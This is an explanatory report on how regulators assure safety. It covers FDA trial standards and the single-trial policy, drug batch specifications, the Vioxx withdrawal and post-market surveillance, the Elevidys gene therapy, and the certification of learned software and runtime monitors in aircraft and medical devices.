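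The calculations by Isakov and colleagues support Tabarrok for the deadliest diseases and his opponents for some others, so they favour varying the standard over loosening it everywhere. The FDA's draft guidance partly does this by allowing a limit above 2.5% in some cases where a disease is severe, rare or lacks good treatments, and a stricter limit where there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work.

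### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally took the 1962 law to require two successful trials. Congress explicitly allowed one trial with supporting evidence in 1997. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one would be the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial reduces the chance of approving a useless drug:

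0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0006

or from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies now understand much better how their drugs work, which provides evidence of another kind. A large trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They add that a poor comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint can mislead two trials as easily as one.

Two trials can share a flaw, much as redundant flight computers can fail from a common cause. Multiplying the trials' false-positive rates accounts for errors due to chance, but not for a shared flaw. The FDA makes the same point in its guidance and considers two trials of different designs more persuasive than two identical ones. This is a good argument against copying a trial, but weak support for running only one. A single trial with a false-positive limit of 0.06% could protect against chance as well as two ordinary trials, with about a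 fifth fewer patients, but no number of patients would protect it against a flaw in its own design.

The FDA's one-trial policy may be a smaller change than it sounds. About two-thirds of the drugs the FDA approved in 2024 already relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that drugs had most often been approved on a single study since 2017, and worried about the strength of the evidence. Deva Puranam, a former quality executive in the drug industry, warns in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that outlying results could be mistaken for breakthroughs.

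Former senior FDA officials also objected to how the agency made and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Prasad left at the end of April 2026 and Makary in May. By July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had written that two of their journal articles did not set FDA policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

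Under its draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA would accept a single trial if it is highly persuasive or if strong evidence from related trials supports it. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets this as making one trial the default, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) interprets it as stopping short of that. A company planning a three-year trial has to guess which interpretation the FDA's reviewers will apply when the trial ends.

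Some diseases have too few patients for an ordinary trial. In November 2025 the FDA officials Makary and Prasad proposed approving treatments tailored to rare genetic faults if the biological reasoning was sound, even without a randomised trial. The FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes as a new way to meet the existing standard. But the two had demanded a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery as the comparison. Under their successors the FDA agreed to review the company's existing data, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*.

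The agency has also tried to shorten the stages around the trials. In September 2026 it launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to reach human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). By November it appeared to have quietly shelved a fast-review scheme that Makary had started (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), and by 1 December it had another acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Such turnover makes it hard for the agency to apply any standard consistently.

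### Where pharmacy is strict about specification

A trial supports claims only about the product that its patients took, so every later batch has to match it. The company writes a specification that covers the drug's identity, strength and purity, and, for a tablet, how fast it dissolves. US rules require the company to test each batch before release. The permitted strength is often within 5% or 10% of the amount on the label.

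Manufacturers cannot ensure a drug's quality just by testing the finished product, because most of the tests destroy the tablet. If a laboratory checks 30 tablets from a batch of a million and finds none defective, it can exclude only a defect rate above about 10% (by the rule of three). Manufacturers therefore also control the process. They fix the ingredients, mixing times and temperatures, show that repeated batches come out alike, and investigate departures from the procedure. Developers of airliner software rely on a disciplined process for much the same reason. If a drug company later changes a supplier or a machine, it may need new evidence and the FDA's approval.

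Antibodies and other biological drugs are harder to standardise because they are large, complicated molecules made by living cells. The Royal Statistical Society cites a warning that batches may vary more and are vulnerable to contamination. A bad batch was one possible explanation for the TGN1412 disaster, but the British regulator found no fault in the manufacturing.

The FDA asks for less manufacturing detail before a small first trial than before a drug goes on sale. Some companies were sending more than it needed for a first trial, and the agency said in June 2026 that they could save 6 to 12 months by sending only what is required at that stage (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

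A batch can also meet an inadequate specification. In 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached American hospitals, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The contaminant behaved so much like heparin that the standard tests did not detect it. Laboratories then had to add tests that could tell the two apart.

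## Vioxx: finding the harm after approval

Contaminated heparin made some patients ill within minutes of an injection, and hospitals soon noticed. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before its maker, Merck, withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators look for such harms through post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence of harm after a product goes on sale and acting on it. For Vioxx, the decisive evidence came from trials that Merck had started for other reasons.

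### A painkiller that spared the stomach

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 drives pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and makes blood platelets clump into clots. By one estimate, ulcers and bleeding from these painkillers each year put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. Vioxx, whose generic name is rofecoxib, blocks COX-2 and largely leaves COX-1 alone. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after trials in about 5,000 patients, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*.

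There was already reason to worry that Vioxx could harm the heart. The body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which discourages clots. In a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, Vioxx roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin in the urine of healthy volunteers. Older painkillers also reduce prostacyclin, but they make platelets less able to form clots. A drug that reduced prostacyclin without affecting platelets might make clots more likely.

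Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. In 1999 doctors in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took naproxen, and half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Half the patients were in the trial for nine months or more. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported the results in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. The Vioxx group had 2.1 cases of ulcers, bleeding and similar problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 in the naproxen group. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

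### Was naproxen protecting the heart?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from it whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Bombardier and colleagues described the difference as a reduction with naproxen. The hypothesis that naproxen was protective was reasonable, because it weakens platelets much as aspirin does, and doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks. The trial excluded patients who were taking aspirin. About 4% of those enrolled had a history of heart disease or stroke for which doctors would normally prescribe aspirin, and these patients had 38% of the heart attacks.

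The size of the difference should have raised more doubt. The editors of the journal that published the trial, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, gave the full count as 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. If Vioxx was harmless, the share of heart attacks that naproxen had prevented was

1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 80%

which is far more than aspirin prevents. With so few heart attacks, however, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 1.68 to 20.13. At the lower end, naproxen would have prevented about 40%, close to the best result for aspirin in a large trial. VIGOR could not rule out either explanation, and Merck had a strong interest in one of them.

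The published paper counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman and colleagues found that at least two of its authors had known about the other three more than four months before publication. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that these three occurred after the trial's cut-off date. The paper's editors later objected that the trial had stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Leaving out the three cases also made the danger look more confined to patients who should have been on aspirin. Among the other patients, the count was 9 heart attacks on Vioxx to 4 on the comparison drug without the three cases, and 12 to 4 with them.

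Later studies mostly contradicted the idea that naproxen was protective. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) used the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan who had taken such painkillers. Serious heart disease was slightly more common among current naproxen users than among people who had stopped taking painkillers. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) pooled the trials and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx years earlier. In their results, as summarised by the family doctors' association AAFP, Vioxx users had 2.93 times as many heart attacks as naproxen users, 1.55 times as many as users of other painkillers, and 1.04 times as many as people on placebo. That pattern would fit naproxen giving some protection, but the confidence intervals were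 too wide to settle the question.

### The trial with a placebo group

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the label did not include a warning about the heart risk until April 2002. Meanwhile, Merck was running APPROVe, a three-year trial to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, which can become cancerous, from returning. In it, 1,287 patients took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took a placebo.

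*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten patients died in each group. The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. About two million people were then taking it, and it had earned $2.5 billion the year before. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label.

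At first the extra risk seemed to appear only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured anyone who had taken Vioxx briefly. That finding came from an unplanned analysis, and few patients had fallen ill in the early months. According to Patient Care Online, Merck later said it had used the wrong statistical test, and its newer analysis suggested that the risk began early.

Whether Merck could have known sooner remains in dispute. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants, and concluded that the danger was apparent nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Merck called their methods flawed. According to MDedge, all the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company and obtained the data through that work.

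### Estimating the number of victims

Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. American pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions. The result implies about 25 days of treatment for each one, or 7.3 million years of use in total. About 1.3 million of those years were at high doses, for which the team took a risk ratio of 5 from VIGOR. For the other 6.0 million, they took a ratio of 2 from APPROVe. A ratio of 5 means four extra cases for every one that would have happened anyway, and a ratio of 2 means one extra. With 7.9 cases of heart disease per 1,000 people a year in the absence of Vioxx, the extra cases come to

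(1.3 million × 4 + 6.0 million × 1) × 0.0079 ≈ 88,000

The upper figure uses a background rate of 12.4 per 1,000. The published range therefore reflects uncertainty about the background rate but not about the risk ratios, which matter at least as much. The team's own study of patient records found ratios of 3.58 for high doses and 1.47 for lower ones, compared with a similar drug, celecoxib. Those ratios would give about 49,000 to 77,000 extra cases. The interval for the lower-dose ratio was 0.99 to 2.17, which just includes no extra risk.

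Other estimates are much larger and less convincing. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply 80 million patients by the 16 extra events per 1,000 seen in APPROVe, but people in that trial took the drug for more than two years on average, while many ordinary patients took it for weeks. *The Tell-Tale Heart* links Vioxx and celecoxib to an 18.5% rise in hospital stays for heart attacks while Vioxx was on sale. American hospitals were treating well over half a million heart attacks a year, so a nationwide rise of that size would mean about 100,000 more each year. More sensitive blood tests for heart attacks came into use in the same period and probably explain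 part of the rise.

### How a common illness hides a drug's share

Suppose 1% of the people taking a drug would have a heart attack each year without it, and the drug doubles that rate. A doctor with 50 such patients will see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years. Each one will look like any other, in a patient who may well be old, overweight or a smoker.

Only a comparison of large groups can reveal the difference. By the usual formula for the size of a trial, detecting a doubling of the risk from 1% to 2% takes about 3,100 people in each group for a year. If the drug raised the risk by only a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%, it would take about 57,000. Thalidomide's harm was easier to identify because the limb defects it caused were otherwise very rare, so a few cases were enough to alarm doctors. The cause of an air crash is even easier to find because the wreckage often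 shows which part failed, whereas a blocked artery does not show whether it would have blocked without the pill.

### Calculating a signal from doctors' reports

The oldest tool of post-market surveillance is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the authorities that a drug may have caused a harm. Nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts cannot calculate a rate of harm. They ask instead whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose that a database holds 100,000 reports:

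| Reports about | Heart attack | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Heart attacks make up 3% of the painkiller's reports and 1% of the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (990 ÷ 99,000) = 3

Under a common rule, a ratio of 2 or more is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 3 based on three reports is much weaker evidence than one based on thirty, so some systems pull ratios based on few reports towards 1 and raise a signal only if the low end of the plausible range is above 2.

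Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. That alone would not spoil the calculation, since the ratio would stay at 3 if doctors reported a tenth of every reaction to every drug. The trouble comes from uneven reporting. If doctors blamed most of the heart attacks on age and reported only 10 of the 30, the ratio would be

(10 ÷ 980) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1

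and the signal would disappear.

Something like this seems to have happened with Vioxx. For *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues went back through the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. The score for Vioxx and heart attacks passed the threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports that eventually arrived, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Publicity and lawsuits had prompted people to report, and by 2006 the score was above 48. The study's listed search terms do not include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack, so it may have missed some earlier reports.

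### Searching health records

Doctors and hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues searched the health records of about 30 million Europeans and found that, by the third quarter of 2000, people taking Vioxx had heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of others. They warn that their method does not correct for other differences between the two groups, and Vioxx users tended to have arthritis. In practice, delays in getting the data could have postponed detection by six months to a year.

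Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British records that deal better with such differences. The first compared patients who had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and it needed three years of data to show a clear risk. The second compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their use in earlier months, and it showed a risk after two years. But Vioxx use was growing quickly, so patients were more likely to be taking it in later months whatever its effects, which probably inflated the second result. Over the whole period, the first method estimated the extra risk at 18% and the second at 83%.

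The FDA set up its own system of this kind, Sentinel, in 2008. Insurers and health organisations keep their records, run the FDA's queries on them and send back the totals. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people. It works best for checking a specific suspicion about a serious event that hospitals record reliably, and it would probably have been useful for Vioxx after VIGOR.

### Acting on a signal

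A regulator that believes a safety signal is real can change the drug's label, restrict who may receive the drug, or take it off the market. American pharmacies, for example, may dispense thalidomide only to registered patients. When the VIGOR results arrived, the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a label with the company. In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and follow-up studies.

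*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received an FDA safety warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. Half of the first actions came more than 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so a stronger warning is the usual outcome. The count could mean that surveillance works well or that approval misses a great deal, and it excludes harms that nobody has found.

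Companies have been slow to finish the follow-up studies they promise. For drugs approved in 2008, Moore and Furberg (2014) found that companies had completed 26 of 85 such studies about five years later. Of 614 studies that the FDA requested in 2009 and 2010, companies had finished just over half after five to six years and had not started about a fifth (Woloshin et al., 2017). Some of these studies had long deadlines, so an unfinished one is not always late. But the FDA often approves a drug expecting such a study to answer a remaining question, and patients take the drug in the meantime.

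### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. One treatment costs $3.2 million, and the therapy brought in almost half of the 2024 product revenue of its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). In June 2024 the FDA extended its approval to patients who could no longer walk, based on a protein in their muscles and without proof that the treatment helped them.

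In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a 16-year-old had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, its gene therapy, according to Xtalks' *FDA Places New Restrictions on Sarepta’s Elevidys Gene Therapy* (2025). A second patient who could not walk also died, and in June the company stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk. In July, after a patient died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all Elevidys shipments. Sarepta at first refused, then paused them for about a week.

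On 14 November the FDA added its strongest warning to the label and withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk (FDA, 2025). It acted about eight months after Sarepta reported the first death, whereas the new Vioxx label came 22 months after the VIGOR results. Liver failure in a teenager within two months of an infusion is an obvious warning, and two deaths were enough to prompt action. The FDA also ordered Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. If none of them suffers liver failure, the result will rule out only rates above 1.5%, by the rule of three.

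## Learned software in aircraft and medical devices

Vioxx was the same molecule when Merck withdrew it as in its first trial, and an airliner's flight software stays as certified until its maker gets a new version approved. Engineers in aviation and medicine now want to use software that has learned its task from examples. In aviation, the main difficulty is showing that such software is reliable enough to install. Medical regulators have already allowed a great deal of it onto the market, and their difficulty is that companies want to keep retraining it.

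### A fixed calculation that nobody can trace

A neural network is a long chain of simple sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total on. Suppose that a neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.3 and a constant of 0.1. If its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, it produces

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.44

and it will do so every time. Training sets the weights, and if the engineers then freeze them, the network always gives the same output for the same input on the same computer, so it is deterministic. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, calls this "learned AI" and separates it from "learning AI", which keeps changing while in use.

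Even a frozen network does not fit the aviation standards. DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements, and training breaks that chain because nobody can trace a weight of −0.3 to a requirement. According to the FAA, the learned algorithm itself takes the place of the lowest-level requirements, and nobody can check those against the requirements above them.

Measuring test coverage does not help either. Level A requires tests to cover the conditions in a program, and a neural network has hardly any. Almost every input passes through every neuron. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

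Engineers can learn something about how conventional software handles similar inputs from a single test, because the same few lines of readable code process them all. Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights which inputs it will treat alike. It may handle two pictures of a runway correctly and fail on a third that looks much the same to a person.

### Steering an aircraft along the runway

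In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at GE's aerospace business, worked through a hypothetical example for the FAA. The system would keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown, which might be useful if the pilots were incapacitated. To make the example a hard test of their method, they assumed that a failure could be catastrophic, which puts the software at level A.

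Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds a separate unit that contains a filter and a neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the line. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot.

The team used an existing network design and public data from Stanford University. The pictures came from a flight simulator, in which a single-engine Cessna moved along one runway at Grant County airport in Washington state. To keep the network small, its designers cropped each picture and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons and two outputs. If the first layer only holds the 128 pixels, the network has 2,290 adjustable numbers. That is tiny by modern standards, but still no one can trace those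 numbers to requirements.

The designers trained one version on each of four lighting conditions and another on all four together. The table gives the average squared error, summed over position and angle, for three of these versions on pictures they were not trained on.

| Tested on | Trained on afternoon | Trained on night | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.9 | 69.6 | 3.2 |
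| Afternoon | 3.3 | 71.1 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 3.3 | 58.1 | 2.7 |
| Night | 68.9 | 21.6 | 15.7 |

The version trained on afternoon pictures also worked on morning and cloudy ones, but its error at night was about 20 times larger. Training on all four conditions reduced the night error to about four to six times the daytime error. The training set had as many night pictures as any other kind, so a shortage of data does not explain the remaining gap. Dark pictures probably contain less information about where the runway is.

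These results show why a maker must define an operating domain, the conditions in which it claims that a system works. Paul and colleagues want customers, engineers and regulators to agree on these conditions in increasing detail, because the conditions determine what data the developers must collect. The data here cover one simulated runway, one aircraft and four kinds of light. An operating domain that these data support would be about as narrow, and it might have to exclude night.

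The amount of test data is also small for a catastrophic hazard. The team had 26,396 test pictures. If the network had made no dangerous error on any of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the error rate of

3 ÷ 26,396 ≈ 1 in 8,800 pictures

and even that assumes that the pictures are independent. The simulator took one every second as the aircraft moved, so neighbouring pictures are nearly alike.

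### A filter, a monitor and a missing fallback

The hazard analysis starts with the aircraft, for which losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic. The team then asked how the network could contribute to either. It might misread a picture that is slightly tilted, stretched or noisy, or receive pictures unlike those in its training, for example after a technician recalibrates a camera. The filter is meant to block pictures unlike the training data before they reach the network.

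A network can also produce a wrong output for an ordinary picture that passes the filter. Engineers expect such errors from learned software and would not usually call them malfunctions, but the team counted them as a failure condition because they could steer the aircraft off the runway. The network cannot detect these errors, so the team assigned that job to the flight management computer, which must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This is a simple runtime monitor, a check that runs while the system is operating.

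The monitor has two weaknesses. The first is that if the three units contain the same network, they share its faults, so on a dark night all three could agree on the wrong position and the monitor would announce nothing. This is the same common-cause failure that limits redundant flight computers. The second is the delay before its announcement. If the system ran ten cycles a second, an airliner that had landed at 70 metres per second would travel about 70 metres in that time.

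Keeping control after the announcement is the harder problem, and the requirement does not cover it. A pilot could take over, but the team also considered a version without one. In that version, switching the system off means losing the steering, which the hazard analysis had already graded as catastrophic. The same happens if the filter blocks all three pictures. A real design would therefore also need something else that could steer. Paul and colleagues present the three-way comparison as a simple illustration, not a finished design.

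Their safety argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that the existing standards do not suit. The first is that the written requirements match what the users need. The second is that the software meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. To support the second property, the team wants the network to be developed and judged on separate data, so that developers cannot tune it to pass.

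The last property is that any part of the software that no requirement calls for does no unacceptable harm. In ordinary software, engineers can find such code and remove it. Nobody can divide a network into needed and unneeded parts, so the team instead has developers list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and show that each one is covered by a requirement on the network's unit or on the equipment that receives its output. This is sensible, but the list must be complete, and the team accepts that this is hard to prove. Boeing's hazard analysis of MCAS was incomplete, even though people could read every line of that software.

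The team also leaves open how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to define an abnormal picture for the filter, and how to check that the data represent the operating domain. Without a failure probability, engineers cannot include the network in a fault tree, so they cannot show that the whole system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

### What aviation regulators accept in late 2026

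None of the guidance that regulators and standards bodies are now writing would yet support this system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said it will at first accept machine learning only below the two highest levels of criticality. It also wants developers to train the network on examples with known answers before it is installed.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its technical guidance that covers systems with more autonomy,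 including some with no person present, and networks that learn by trial and error.

The guidance describes what a developer should prove. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, how the developer chose and labelled its data, and how anyone will notice if performance declines in service. It also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds illustrates the risk of relying on a person to step in.

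The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the US, are jointly preparing a technical standard on machine learning for the industry. It would do for learned software part of what DO-178C does for ordinary code. According to the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324*, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented at an FAA meeting, the first edition is limited to networks that do not change in service and to level C or below. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of how to extend it to learning by trial and error is due in June 2027.

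The FAA has taken the opposite approach and begun with individual products. Under its roadmap, it keeps the existing safety rules wherever they work, starts with low-risk uses and adjusts its methods as experience grows. For each new kind of product, the FAA and the company agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be enough. Collins Aerospace has such an agreement for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network has a low software level, D, and replaces a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

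The roadmap requires a safety assessment for every new version of a learned system. It also avoids calling AI a copilot, because the designer remains responsible for what the software does.

Starting at lower levels has a good statistical justification. Suppose that 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with a new network on board. After one year without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

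3 ÷ (100 × 3,000) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is the limit for a major failure, the kind that corresponds to level C. Level B corresponds to a limit 100 times lower, and the same fleet would need a century to support it. Service experience can therefore check a claim at level C fairly soon, provided that crews notice and report the failures, but it cannot justify moving up to level A. That will take a better understanding of how networks fail.

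The pilots' association AOPA reported in October 2025 that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. It quoted the head of the Swiss company Daedalean, who expected his firm's camera system for spotting other aircraft to be the first.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators have approved machine learning much faster in medical devices than in aircraft. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use it, most of them for reading scans. A company can test the software on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses, and a doctor usually sees the result before anyone acts on it. A wrong answer also harms at most one patient, so the FDA can accept error rates that no aviation regulator would allow in a flight-control system.

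Regulators also require less to approve a device than to approve a drug. Most new devices reach the American market after their makers show, often without a clinical trial, that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. But a maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrains its software every few months could be applying continually.

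In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for AI software should describe the specific changes the company intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each one, and the benefits and risks of the changes. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, goes through the ordinary process.

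An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows people who are not ultrasound specialists how to move the probe to scan a heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Specialists judged the images of 237 patients good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The company's application to the FDA included a plan for later changes to the algorithm.

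The tests in a plan should compare every new version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Suppose that a program detects bleeding in the brain, and the company checks each new version on 300 scans that show a bleed. If it finds 285, or 95%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 97%, so a real drop of two percentage points could go unnoticed. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five such drops could take the rate from 95% to 85% without any single test showing a clear decline. NASA's standards for booster damage on the Shuttle slipped in the same way.

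### Clinical software that the FDA does not review

A change control plan matters only for software that is submitted to the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded some programs that advise doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The main condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for the advice and do not have to rely on it. Programs that analyse scans or other medical signals are still devices.

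In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly and generally treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation as a device. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

Critics object that many tools that influence treatment have had no outside review, and a sepsis warning system from the medical records company Epic is their best-known example. Hundreds of American hospitals used it without any FDA authorisation. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The system missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so the share of alerts that were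 right was

(2,552 − 1,709) ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

The test covered one hospital system, and results elsewhere may differ. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Hospitals had already been using the model for years when an independent team first published a test on this scale.

The argument for the exclusion is that the FDA could not review every program that reminds a doctor of a guideline, and that doctors have always used unreviewed sources, such as textbooks. This argument holds as long as doctors check the advice. A doctor who receives eight alerts for every real case may start to ignore them, and one who has found a tool reliable may stop checking its advice. The exclusion therefore depends on an assumption about human behaviour, as Boeing's hazard grading did, and nobody has to test that assumption before hospitals start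 using the software.

### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

All of these schemes have to divide the assurance between the learned software and what surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that developers have concentrated on the wrong part. They say that as AI takes over more of a system's work, attention shifts from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They consider it intractable to train an opaque model to behave as its makers intend (alignment).

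One alternative is to treat the learned component as an untrusted black box. Engineers work out what harm the whole system could do in its particular use, then add external checks, backups and barriers so that no single failure causes an accident. Two proponents of this approach want regulators to judge the deployed system in its setting and to require these safeguards in high-risk uses.

Aviation already has designs of this kind. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe pairing a complex function with a simple monitor that can disconnect it. The monitor would meet the level A requirements, and the network could then meet those of a lower level, such as C. They note that the design suits functions whose loss matters less than their malfunction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, EASA does not allow a lower level for a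 network simply because the network is one part of a larger system.

The design puts a heavy burden on the monitor. Suppose that a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the monitor may miss only one dangerous output in a million:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Engineers could show this by testing only if the monitor caught three million dangerous outputs in a row. They therefore have to justify the monitor by analysis, so it must be simple enough to specify and verify by traditional methods. For example, a short program can reject any command that would bank an aircraft too steeply, because engineers know the safe angle in advance.

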